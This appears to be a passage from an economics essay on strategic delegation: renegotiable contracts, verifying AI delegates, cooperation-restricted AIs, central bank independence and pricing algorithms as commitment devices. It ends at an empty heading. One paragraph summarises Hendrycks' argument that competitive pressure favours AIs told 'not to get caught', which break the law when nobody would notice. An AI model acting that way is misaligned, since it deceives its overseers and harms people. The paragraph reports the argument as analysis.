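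Player 2 can agree here without trusting the delegate because it offers to pay more, whereas in the bargaining game it asks to pay less, so she has to worry about being cheated.

Private information can be another obstacle to renegotiation. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they will renegotiate as soon as the competitor enters, so the contract does not deter entry. But if one side knows something the other does not, the contract can still have an effect after entry and may keep the competitor out. Private information usually makes it harder for the parties to a contract to share risk, but Dewatripont points out that it can help them commit against outsiders.

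Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, considered two principals who publicly announce their agents' contracts and can then secretly change them. Whether the announcement still has any effect depends on whether the agents' choices are substitutes or complements, and on whether each side's actions help or hurt the other. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen's summary, Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) found that some renegotiable contracts still work as commitments when the principal and agent cannot freely transfer gains between them. The two may then have no way to share what they would gain by dropping the threat.

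Contracts can also be designed to create the necessary ignorance. In *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) designed contracts that prevent any renegotiation by generating extra private information. They show that smart contracts, which are programs running on a public blockchain, can do this without a trusted third party. Their model concerns a principal who wants to motivate her own agent, with no rival to threaten. To use the method for a threat, a principal would still have to show that it worked in her game and that the rival understood it.

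### What a rival can verify about software

A firm can show a rival its negotiating program but use a different version to answer the rival's offer. It may already be running that version, or it may switch once the offer arrives. Secretly updating the program has the same effect as secretly renegotiating a human agent's contract, and it is easier because the firm does not need the program's consent.

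Cryptography solves part of this problem. The firm can publish a digital fingerprint of the program, and some processors can sign a statement about which program they have loaded. But player 1 also needs assurance that nobody can replace the program before it answers.

Software also makes it harder to keep the principal from learning what was offered. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, the threat to reject a stingy offer is credible because player 2, the principal, cannot see the offer, but a negotiating program can easily record every offer it receives. If player 2 can read the record and step in before the program answers, she will accept the stingy offer. To make the threat credible, she would have to give up either her access to the record or her power to intervene.

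Even the right version of a program may be hard to understand. A large language model consists of billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a set of rules. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that AI systems built like today's neural networks will be able to understand each other by inspecting source code, as early discussions of AI safety often imagined. Such systems could be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, for example, and still cannot explain most of what it does. A system might also pass inspection after changing something in its surroundings that the inspector never sees.

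A rival who has the model's weights can run it on thousands of stingy offers and count the refusals, so he may not need to understand the weights. In the two-move game, he should pick R if he expects the delegate to refuse L more than half the time, so a rough estimate may be enough. In Koçkesen and Ok's game, where a successful stingy offer is worth $5, he would have to expect a refusal at least 80% of the time to be deterred. But he also needs the owner's instructions to the model, since the model may refuse an offer under one set of instructions and accept it under another. If he has only the weights, his position is close to that of a rival facing a secret contract.

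Leskelä considers leaving verification to an arbitrator, a much more capable AI system that several parties would build together so that none of them could secretly bias it. This would be expensive, and the arbitrator might still have to judge an agent partly by its history and small inconsistencies in its behavior. A cheaper option is a chain of trust, in which two agents that cannot verify each other both trust a third. One might trust the third agent because it shares components with it, and the other because it has dealt with that agent before. Either method would make threats as well as promises easier to believe, unless the agents could commit only to cooperation.

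## Delegates restricted to cooperation

A delegate can make promises credible as well as threats. A promise commits a principal to treat a rival well when she would rather take advantage of him. In the earlier quantity example, the firms' combined profit would be highest if each produced 15 units. The price would be 70 and each firm would earn 450, compared with 400 when each manager maximizes his own firm's profit. But a profit-maximizing manager who expected his rival to produce 15 units would produce 22.5 and earn about 506. Each owner needs to know that the other's manager will not do this.

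### A contract that stops rewarding profit

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one principal better off without making another worse off. Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, describes their contract as one in which the delegate's pay rises with the principal's payoff only until that payoff reaches the level that maximizes the principals' joint payoff.

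In the example, each manager's pay would rise with profit up to 450 and then stay flat. If manager 2 produces 15 units, manager 1 reaches the 450 target by producing 15 as well, and the extra profit from producing 22.5 would not raise his pay.

Owner 2 cannot gain by writing a more aggressive contract. The firms can earn at most 900 together, so firm 2 can earn more than 450 only by pushing firm 1 below its target. Manager 1's contract calls for restraint only while firm 1 meets that target, so manager 1 would respond by maximizing profit. Against a profit-maximizer, firm 2 can earn at most 450, the profit of a Stackelberg leader.

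One weakness is that when manager 2 produces 15 units, manager 1 gets the same pay for any output from 15 to 30, but only 15 lets the other firm reach its target. The managers could also settle on 20 units each, although both would then be paid less. Merzoni argues that because so many different actions earn the same pay, the result would not hold under moral hazard, where the principal must motivate a delegate whose effort it cannot observe.

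Merzoni's own model lets owners and managers renegotiate once before production, and everyone sees the result. A manager can then accept a contract that pays him enough only if both firms limit their output. If the rival owner chooses an aggressive contract, the manager will demand new terms, both firms will renegotiate, and the owners will end up with the usual sales contracts, which bring them 288 each in the example. Both owners cooperate to avoid this outcome. Renegotiation ruined the threat in the two-move game because it happened after player 1 had moved, but here it happens before either firm produces.

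Cooperation between owners may be bad for everyone else. When the firms restrict output to 15 units each, the owners gain 100 in total, but their customers' surplus falls from 800 to 450.

Visible contracts do not guarantee cooperation either. Miller and Pazgal showed that flexible enough contracts can also sustain outcomes that are bad for both owners. In *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, Polo and Tedeschi proved a version of this result for a broader class of delegation games, where any individually rational outcome, meaning one that gives each principal at least what she could secure on her own, can be an equilibrium.

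### Delegates that respond to each other

A delegate can also make cooperation depend on whom it faces. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple whose settlement is a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward anyone else. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse gains by switching to a tough one, because the other side's lawyer would immediately become aggressive.

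Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) developed a version for software in which the players' programs can read each other. A program might cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they will cooperate even in a game played only once.

Conditions like these can be contradictory. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. They avoid the problem by making each delegate respond to the other delegate's type, not its eventual action. With suitable delegates, players can then reach any feasible payoffs that are individually rational. *Observable Contracts as Commitments* (Katz 2006) obtains a similar result for contracts that depend on one another, even when principals cannot observe what their agents do. Merzoni doubts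 that competing firms could use such contracts, since the contracts amount to an open commitment to cooperate.

### An AI that cannot defect

Ao and Wu consider a simpler delegate, an AI that can only cooperate. In their model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once. The table shows the payoffs in their numerical example.

| A person | The other person | The first person's payoff |
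|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | R = 3 |
| cooperates | defects | S = 0 |
| defects | cooperates | T = 5 |
| defects | defects | P = 1 |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect if they can. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit, b = 3, when both people cooperate, which makes mutual cooperation worth 6 to them. Nobody can see which type another person is.

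Suppose a conditional cooperator thinks the other person will cooperate with probability p. She expects 6p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) from defecting, so she will cooperate only if p is at least one half. The general threshold is (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S). Since selfish people never cooperate, conditional cooperators will cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. Below that share everyone defects, even when two conditional cooperators meet.

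Now suppose that each person chooses one of two AIs to act for her, and that each sees the other's choice before acting. One AI, which Ao and Wu call "moral", can only cooperate. The other can cooperate or defect, as its user prefers.

Even if 40% of people are conditional cooperators, they will defect when two unrestricted AIs meet. But a conditional cooperator with an unrestricted AI will cooperate with a restricted one, because mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her and defecting only 5. When everyone else's AI is unrestricted, a conditional cooperator who chooses the restricted AI therefore raises her payoff from 1 to 6 if she meets another conditional cooperator, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if she meets a selfish person. The first person to adopt it gains on average if conditional cooperators make up more than (P − S)/(R + b − S) of the population, which is one sixth in the example.

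Not all conditional cooperators adopt the restricted AI. As more of them switch to it, selfish people make up a larger share of those still using the unrestricted AI, so there is less to gain from making a promise to that group. If 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, 70% of them choose the restricted AI, which is 28% of the population. Some people therefore cooperate, whereas nobody would have done so without the restricted AI.

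### Why demand disappears

Selfish people never choose the restricted AI, but they benefit the most from it because they get 5 whenever they meet someone who uses it. At a 40% share, selfish people earn an average of 2.12, while conditional cooperators earn about 1.31, not counting the extra benefit they get from mutual cooperation. Without AI, each group would earn 1.

Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, and fewer people use the restricted AI. When conditional cooperators' share has fallen to 30%, only 16% of the population uses it, and at 20% only 4% does. At one sixth, nobody does. Everyone then defects and both types earn 1, so the decline stops.

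Without the restricted AI, everyone would have defected from the beginning, and conditional cooperators would have remained 40% of the population. The AI produces cooperation for a while but ultimately reduces the share of conditional cooperators.

This result is theoretical, and Ao and Wu offer no evidence that real preferences change in this way or of how long the change would take. The result also depends on the AI cooperating with everyone, including people who are visibly free to defect. Such people could not exploit a delegate like the flexible lawyer, and selfish people would have a reason to use one too.

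Ao and Wu test how far the result depends on their other assumptions:

- **People do not always see which AI they face.** If they see it only half the time, the restricted AI is less useful as a promise, and people stop using it when conditional cooperators fall to one third of the population instead of one sixth. Poor visibility therefore weakens cooperation but preserves more of the people who are inclined to cooperate.
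- **The restriction sometimes fails.** If it fails at random 20% of the time, others still trust it enough to cooperate, and its user occasionally gets a chance to defect. This makes the AI more attractive, so people keep using it until conditional cooperators are down to one seventh. The user cannot choose when the restriction fails, so this is not the same as an override.
- **People can refuse to deal with each other.** There is then an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, uses the restricted AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. They all earn 3, so conditional cooperators do not decline. But there are also equilibria in which they do. If refusing brings each person 0.5, for example, conditional cooperators can lose ground even when they make up between one twelfth and one sixth of the population, a range in which the original model has no such decline.

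### Whether competition removes constraints

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a more direct reason to expect constrained AI to lose out. A company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible competitor tells its own AI not to get caught. Hendrycks argues that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better "because they have more options". An AI that can break the law may rarely do so, but it will have an advantage when breaking the law is profitable and nobody would notice. Companies and governments will then adopt the more successful agents to keep up with their rivals.

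The argument that constrained AI will decline is strongest when others can't see the constraint or wouldn't respond to it. When others do respond, having fewer options can be an advantage, as it was for Schelling's house buyer. In Ao and Wu's model, conditional cooperators choose the restricted AI because of what it cannot do. The restricted AI eventually disappears because its success favors selfish people, not because the constraint was useless to its users. Both arguments predict this decline, but they suggest different remedies. If people can identify unconstrained agents and refuse to deal with them, a constraint may become a condition of doing business.

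Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review other, more optimistic evolutionary models, in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate can stabilize cooperation, depending on how strongly selection favors higher payoffs. The cooperative agents in these models are a fixed part of the population, whereas Ao and Wu's restricted AIs exist only as long as people want to use them.

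### Faithful delegates can still get in each other's way

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates a principal's control over her delegate from cooperation between delegates. Each can fail because preferences differ (poor alignment) or because capabilities are limited. A self-driving car might take the highway when its passenger prefers the scenic route, which is an alignment failure, or miscalculate which route is best, which is a capability failure. Cooperation may fail even when control is perfect, as when two cars serve their own passengers perfectly but cause a traffic jam.

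In one example, each of two cars can take the highway or a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 if it has the highway to itself and 2 if it has the beachfront road to itself. If both take the highway, they each get 3, and if both take the beachfront road, they each get 0. The highway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3. If they split up, the average would be 4.

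Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much such failures can cost the principals on average. In simplified form, it is

loss ≤ misalignment + r × [mistakes + (1 − C) × gap] + remainder

The gap is the difference between the delegates' best possible average payoff and their average payoff in the worst equilibrium, and C measures how well they cooperate, from 0 to 1. The factor r converts the delegates' payoffs into the principals', and the remainder allows for delegates who give the principals' interests the wrong relative weights. If the passengers want exactly what their cars want and the cars make no mistakes, the gap, which is 1, is the only source of loss, so the average loss is at most 1 − C. In other games, the loss can be almost as large as the whole range of possible payoffs, even when every delegate is perfectly faithful and competent.

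Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten possible outcomes. The principals did better as any of the measures improved, but alignment mattered more than capabilities, because coordination is fairly easy in such small games.

Their analysis does not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of delegate. When principals can respond, some misalignment may serve them better than full alignment, as it does for the owners whose managers stop caring about profit above 450.

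## Central banks: rules, discretion and a conservative delegate

A delegate with different goals can help a principal even when there is no rival to influence. The best-known case is monetary policy. A government that controls monetary policy directly is tempted to create more inflation than people expect, and people know this. Many governments have therefore handed control to a central bank, and some economists advise governments to choose a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

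### Why the best plan may not last

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can do badly by always choosing the best policy for the current situation. For example, a government may not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But people expect that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them anyway, and the government then pays for the dams.

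Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when the government makes it but no longer best when it is time to carry it out. The plan stops being best because, by the time the government acts, people have already made decisions based on what they expected it to do. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even when the government considers the whole future.

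Inflation works in a similar way. Workers and firms agree on wages that allow for the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and firms produce more. A simple version of the model has two equations:

output gap = inflation − expected inflation + shock

loss = inflation² + w × (output gap − k)²

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. The government wants to minimize a loss that depends on *w*, the importance it gives to output, and *k*, how far above normal it would like output to be. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, explain that the government may want extra output because taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work too little. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981,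 so one extra percentage point of inflation would have saved it about $10 billion.

Suppose w is 0.5, k is 4 and there is no shock. If everyone expected zero inflation, the government would choose 1.33%, and output would rise 1.33% above normal. But people can work this out, so they expect more inflation, which leads the government to choose more. This stops at 2% (w × k), where the cost of slightly more inflation cancels out the benefit of surprising people. Because people expect the 2%, output stays at its normal level.

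Its loss is then 12. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, output would be the same but its loss would be only 8. Promising zero inflation and then breaking the promise would reduce its loss further, to 5.33, but only while people believe the promise.

Barro and Gordon considered whether reputation could replace a binding rule. In their model, people trust the government unless it broke its word in the previous period, in which case they expect high inflation for one period. In the example, the government would gain 2.67 by cheating and lose 4 the next year, so it will keep its word if it gives next year's loss at least two-thirds as much weight as this year's gain. In Barro and Gordon's own version, however, the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation is as large as the later loss, so a government that discounts the future can't sustain zero inflation. The lowest rate it can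 sustain is between zero and the rate it would choose without a rule, and the less it cares about the future, the higher that rate is.

### A banker who cares less about output

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, who puts more weight on inflation than society does. If the banker's w is 0.1, people expect her to choose 0.4% inflation, and she does. Output stays at its normal level, and the loss by the government's own measure falls from 12 to 8.16.

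The disadvantage appears when an unexpected shock hits the economy after people have agreed on wages. Suppose a jump in oil prices causes a supply shock of −3. The government would let inflation rise from 2% to 3%, limiting the output gap to −2. The banker lets inflation rise only from 0.4% to 0.67%, so the gap is −2.73.

Rogoff therefore found that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight, which depends on the size of the shocks. In the example, a banker with a w of 0.1 is ideal if the shocks have a standard deviation of about 2.3. If the standard deviation were above 6.6, the government would do better to keep the decision than to appoint her.

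A conservative banker also needs to be independent. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, treat policy as a weighted average of what the banker and the government want. If the banker's weight is one half, inflation in the example is 0.67% instead of 0.4%. To bring it back to 0.4%, the government would need a banker with a w of about 0.056. A more conservative banker can thus make up for a bank's lower independence.

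### Fixed rules and incentive contracts

A law that requires zero inflation would remove the temptation completely, but it would also prevent any response to shocks. A rule can also become outdated. *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (Rogoff, 2021) gives the example of Milton Friedman, who wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply. Changes in payment systems, which Friedman did not foresee, later made the demand for money very unstable.

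Under the incentive contract Carl Walsh proposed in 1995, the government appoints a banker who shares its preferences, but fines her for each point of inflation above a target and rewards her for each point below it. In the example, a fine worth 4 units of loss per point exactly cancels the temptation. Because the fine per point is constant, it does not distort her response to shocks.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Inflation after a shock of −3 | Output gap after the shock |
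|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2% | 3% | −2 |
| Conservative banker | 0.4% | 0.67% | −2.73 |
| Nobody (fixed rule) | 0% | 0% | −3 |
| Banker with Walsh's contract | 0% | 1% | −2 |

Lars Svensson showed that setting an inflation target below the rate the government wants would have the same effect. In this example, the government would tell a banker who shares its preferences to aim for −2%, and she would deliver zero inflation on average.

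The contract looks best in theory, but Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, note that real examples are hard to find. The government must know the banker's preferences to set the right fine. People must also believe that the government will collect the fine, even though it would have welcomed the surprise inflation.

### An override that is costly to use

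In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, the government appoints a conservative central banker and can override the banker's decisions, but it incurs a fixed loss when it does. Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (1996) set out the equations in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited*.

The sequence is as follows. The government appoints the banker, people form their expectations, the shock occurs, and the banker chooses inflation. The government then accepts her choice or pays c and sets inflation itself. With the loss function above, the government gains

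(1 + w) × (its preferred inflation − the banker's choice)²

by overriding her, before paying the cost. It will accept any choice that keeps this gain at or below c. The banker can therefore differ from the government by up to √(c/(1 + w)) points.

Suppose c is 6, so she can differ by 2 points. Suppose also that large shocks are rare enough that people still expect about 0.4% inflation.

| Shock | Inflation the banker prefers | Inflation the government prefers | Gain from overriding her preferred choice | Inflation she chooses |
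|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40% | 1.47% | 1.7 | 0.40% |
| −3 | 0.67% | 2.47% | 4.8 | 0.67% |
| −6 | 0.95% | 3.47% | 9.5 | 1.47% |
| −9 | 1.22% | 4.47% | 15.8 | 2.47% |

After the two smaller shocks, overriding the central banker would do the government more harm than good, so she sets the policy she prefers. After the larger ones, she moves policy just close enough to the government's preference that it has nothing to gain by overriding her. The government never uses the override, but the possibility of using it changes what she does. In Schelling's terms, the override is a warning rather than a threat, because the government would prefer to override her if she ignored the possibility.

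The banker yields much sooner in a recession than in a boom. She starts to give way when the shock is below about −3.9, but the government would force her to cut inflation further only if a favorable shock exceeded 12.6. Because the government always wants extra output, it disagrees with her most when output is low. Lossani and colleagues think this fits the Federal Reserve, which they describe as largely free in normal times but under pressure in bad ones.

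Lohmann showed that this arrangement is better than a fully independent banker, whether or not she is conservative. Mihov and Sibert object that it implausibly requires the government to choose both her preferences and the penalty for overriding her precisely. Real override clauses are also vague. The British Treasury, for example, can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and a government might claim that ordinary difficulties qualify.

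Mihov and Sibert instead propose a committee of two members with overlapping terms. Nobody else knows whether a new member is a hawk, who always votes for zero inflation, or a dove, who would like to surprise people with inflation. A new dove has a reason to vote like a hawk at first, because a reputation for toughness lowers expected inflation and makes a later surprise less harmful. But after a large shock, helping the economy matters more to the dove than building that reputation. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation low in normal times and respond in emergencies, without government intervention.

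### Whoever appoints the banker can dismiss her

The penalty for overriding the central banker is crucial in Lohmann's model. If it were zero, the government could wait until people had agreed on wages expecting 0.4% inflation, then replace the conservative banker with one who shared its own preferences. Its loss would fall from 8.16 to 6.45 even without a shock. People would foresee this and expect 2% inflation from the start, so appointing the conservative banker would achieve nothing.

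Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that if nothing binds the government, the government and the central bank together still face the problem. A contract between them doesn't solve it, for much the same reason that a renegotiable contract failed in the two-move game. Jensen showed formally in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (1997) that delegation does not make policy credible if the government can change the delegate freely.

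Jensen also found that making the banker harder to replace improves outcomes that fall short of the ideal, but makes the ideal policy harder to sustain. In terms of Barro and Gordon's model, a government has less to fear from losing its reputation if a banker who is hard to replace will limit inflation afterwards.

Rogoff recalls that referees raised a similar objection to his 1985 paper, calling an independent central bank a superficial veil that the government could remove whenever it liked. He answers that independence creates barriers to interference, which may be enough even if a determined government could overcome them. Giordani and Spagnolo's *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* (2001) traces such barriers to political institutions, which can slow down a change in the delegate's terms, reduce what the government would gain from it, or prevent it altogether. The paper gives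 the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. Its independence rests on a treaty that no member government can change alone.

*Delegation of Monetary Policy* shows that a suitable combination of announced and actual incentives for the central bank can sustain zero inflation in some economies where the government cares too little about the future for its own reputation to do so.

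McCallum also denied that a central bank without a binding commitment must give in to temptation. Its officials may understand that repeated attempts to surprise people will only bring inflation, and so refrain. If so, low inflation may owe more to what central bankers have learned than to how governments appoint them.

### What independence has achieved

In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared industrial countries and found that those with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation. Output was no more variable in these countries, even though Rogoff's model predicts that a conservative banker will stabilize output less.

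Lossani and colleagues suggest that elections explain the difference. People have to agree on wages before they know which party will win, so if the two parties prefer different rates of inflation, either result is a surprise that moves output. An independent bank responds less to shocks but also reduces these surprises. Levine and Mandilaras (2006) suggest that international trade is part of the explanation, and predict that the trade-off between inflation and output will return if all countries delegate and their economies become more integrated.

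The correlation may not show that independence lowers inflation, because a country whose citizens strongly dislike inflation may be more likely both to create an independent bank and to keep inflation low. Critics also doubt the measures of independence, which are mostly based on what the law says. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that legal independence is a poor predictor of policy and that the priority a society gives to stable prices matters more.

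The timing of reforms is somewhat stronger evidence. Rogoff notes that 45 countries had inflation above 40% in 1992, and that inflation fell around the world as governments made their central banks more independent. He accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped, but thinks the dates when different countries brought inflation down point mainly to independence.

Carola Binder found in 2018 that about 10% of central banks face political pressure in an average period, and that this pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. To estimate its causal effects, Thomas Drechsel collected records of contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and used President Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns. He found that pressure for easier policy raised prices persistently without increasing economic activity. Kydland and Prescott's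 model predicts the same result once people expect the government to get the easier policy it wants.

In Turkey, an extreme case, President Erdoğan wanted low interest rates and dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022. Elsewhere, inflation rose in 2021 and 2022, but people still expected it to be low in the long run. According to the Hoover Institution (2024), Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, credited the later fall in inflation mostly to central banks' independence and credibility. This is an official's judgment rather than a test, and supply problems also eased during those years.

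Since 2025 the Federal Reserve has come under unusual pressure from President Trump, who demanded lower interest rates. In August 2025 he announced that he was dismissing Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations she denied. The law lets a president remove governors only for cause. Cook sued, and in October the Supreme Court left her in office until it could hear the case. In January 2026 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened criminal charges over his testimony to Congress. He called this a pretext for influencing interest rates. The law made it slow and difficult to remove Cook, as the replies to McCallum would suggest. But the government in Lohmann's model can only accept or override a decision, whereas a real one can also put pressure on the officials who resist.

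### A public instead of a rival

In the two-move game, player 2 gained at player 1's expense by hiring a delegate. A central bank's commitment is aimed at the public, which also gains from it. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even in a society of identical households. People who have agreed on wages expecting low inflation generally want the bank to deliver it, and they can vote against a government that interferes.

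The public also gets more evidence than player 1 did, because it can watch what the bank does every few weeks, while a negotiator's threat to refuse may never be tested. Law and reputation can then support each other, since people notice when a government tries to change the bank's mandate or remove its head.

These protections can work even if the government can eventually overcome them. Surprise inflation helps only if it arrives before people adjust. If the government first has to pass a law or win a court case, people can raise their wage demands in the meantime, and much of the benefit disappears. Player 1 has no such opportunity, because he has already made his offer by the time player 2 reconsiders.

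## Pricing algorithms as commitments

Retail prices are public, so a seller can learn how a competitor's pricing software behaves without seeing the code. Two properties of this software matter for strategic delegation. It can react to a rival's price before the rival can change that price again, and it sets prices far more often than its owner rewrites it.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in the category. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

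The second property, commitment, is harder to observe from outside. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that a firm typically lets its software update prices many times before changing the instructions, which commits the firm to a pricing strategy in advance. Vendors advertise both properties. One promises to react to competitors' changes within 90 seconds, and another tells sellers to "set it and forget it".

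Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives a simple example of how a seemingly aggressive pricing rule can raise both retailers' prices. Two retailers would ordinarily charge $15, but one installs a program that always undercuts the other by $3. If the retailer without the program stays at $15, it loses customers to a rival charging $12. Cutting its price would not win them back, because the program would immediately cut too. It does better to choose whatever price earns it the most with a constant gap of $3, perhaps $20, which puts the retailer with the program at $17.

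### Commitment is different from learned collusion

Most research on pricing software has asked whether programs can learn to collude. In an influential 2020 study, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn. The programs came to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a time and then gradually raised them again. This fits the definition of collusion in Harrington's *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, where firms collude if their strategies reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices.

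In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) doubted that self-learning programs could yet manage this in real markets, which are much more complicated than the simulations. High prices also do not always depend on punishment. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved that firms using Q-learning can get stuck at a high price because they never tried undercutting and so never learned that it pays. The same process can also leave them stuck at the competitive price.

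Ordinary collusion requires every firm to value its future profits enough to pass up a quick gain. Committing to a pricing algorithm can work with only one sophisticated firm, even if its rivals care only about today's profit, as long as they respond sensibly to the algorithm. Neither strategy requires the firms to make an agreement, which is the usual target of antitrust law.

### A program that reacts fast and stays the same

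*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) combines the two properties in one model. A firm with a pricing program competes against a rival without one. They sell similar products, and demand is the same as in the earlier case of managers who compete in prices. Both firms set a price at the start of each period. After a delay, the program detects the rival's price and can change its firm's price, while the rival has to wait until the next period.

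The speed advantage, α, is the share of the rival's pricing period that remains after the program has reacted. If the rival changes its price every hour and the program reacts after 15 minutes, α is 0.75. α is 0 if the program cannot react before the rival's next move, and 1 if it reacts instantly.

Commitment depends on γ, the probability that the firm cannot change its program at the start of a given period. If the rival reprices daily and the firm revises its program once a month on average, γ is about 0.97. A firm that cares little about the future gains little from being bound, so the model multiplies γ by the firm's discount factor, β. The table shows what happens when the speed advantage and commitment are each absent or as strong as possible.

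| The program has | Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

With commitment only, the firm leads with a higher price, as it did when only one owner gave her manager a softer contract. With speed only, the rival leads with the higher price, because it knows the program will respond to whatever price it sets. Either property alone brings the firm only a modest gain.

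With both, the firm earns more than the 1.00 it would get if the two firms colluded perfectly and each charged 2.00. It uses the following rule:

- If the rival charges 2.15, charge 1.93.
- If the rival charges anything else, charge (2 + the rival's price) ÷ 3.

The formula in the second line gives the firm's most profitable response to the rival's price. If the rival charges anything other than 2.15, its best price is 1.14. The program then charges 1.05, and the rival earns 0.76. The rival also earns 0.76 by charging 2.15, so it has no reason to choose a different price.

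This is the rival's incentive constraint. The firm can choose any pair of target prices, provided that no other price would bring the rival more than it gets at the target:

rival's profit at the target ≥ (1 − α) × its profit before the program reacts + α × its profit afterwards

A slower program makes the constraint harder to meet. If α were 0.75, the rival could cut its price to 1.19, and the firm's price would stay at 1.93 for a quarter of the period. The rival would earn 0.89 over the whole period, so the firm would have to offer it terms that earn it more than 0.76. Brown and MacKay calculate that a fully committed firm earns more than its share of collusive profit once α exceeds roughly 0.5.

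The rival's price of 2.15 is above even the collusive price, because the firm gains when some of the rival's customers switch to its own product. The firm sells 0.62 units and the rival only 0.35. Consumer surplus is 0.97, slightly below the 1.00 under collusion and far below the 2.25 when neither firm has a program. The firms' combined profit is also a little lower than under collusion.

### Why it pays to be unable to change the program

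Suppose the program reacts instantly, but the firm can rewrite it at any time. Once the rival has posted 2.15, the firm could drop its price from 1.93 to 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21. The rival can predict this, so it charges 1.14 instead, and the firm earns 0.82. The firm therefore earns 0.39 more, or almost 50%, when it cannot change its own program.

Undercutting a rival that refuses to charge 2.15 is credible without a commitment, because the firm wants to do it anyway. Dorner points out that when such a response costs a firm nothing, it is unclear whether to call it punishment, since competitive firms do the same. In Schelling's terms it is a warning, and speed makes it effective because the rival has little time to profit from a price cut. The firm does have to commit to a promise that it will not undercut a rival that charges 2.15, even when it could earn more by doing so. The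 ability to override the algorithm would destroy that promise, even if the firm meant to use it only to correct mistakes.

In the model, γ is a given number, but real owners can usually rewrite their programs. Some may leave theirs unchanged because revising them takes time. Brown and MacKay quote a website that recommends a repricing tool because it "eliminates any rash pricing decisions", but a tool that is easy to switch off would do this only for a seller who wanted to be restrained.

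An online platform could supply a firmer commitment, since it can control how often sellers update their prices and switch rules. Brown and MacKay find that a platform interested only in its sellers' total profit would give one of them full commitment and an α of about 0.8. A platform that gave customers' surplus at least as much weight as profit would allow neither. If the platform sold its own products, it would have reason to keep both for itself.

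### What the rival has to know

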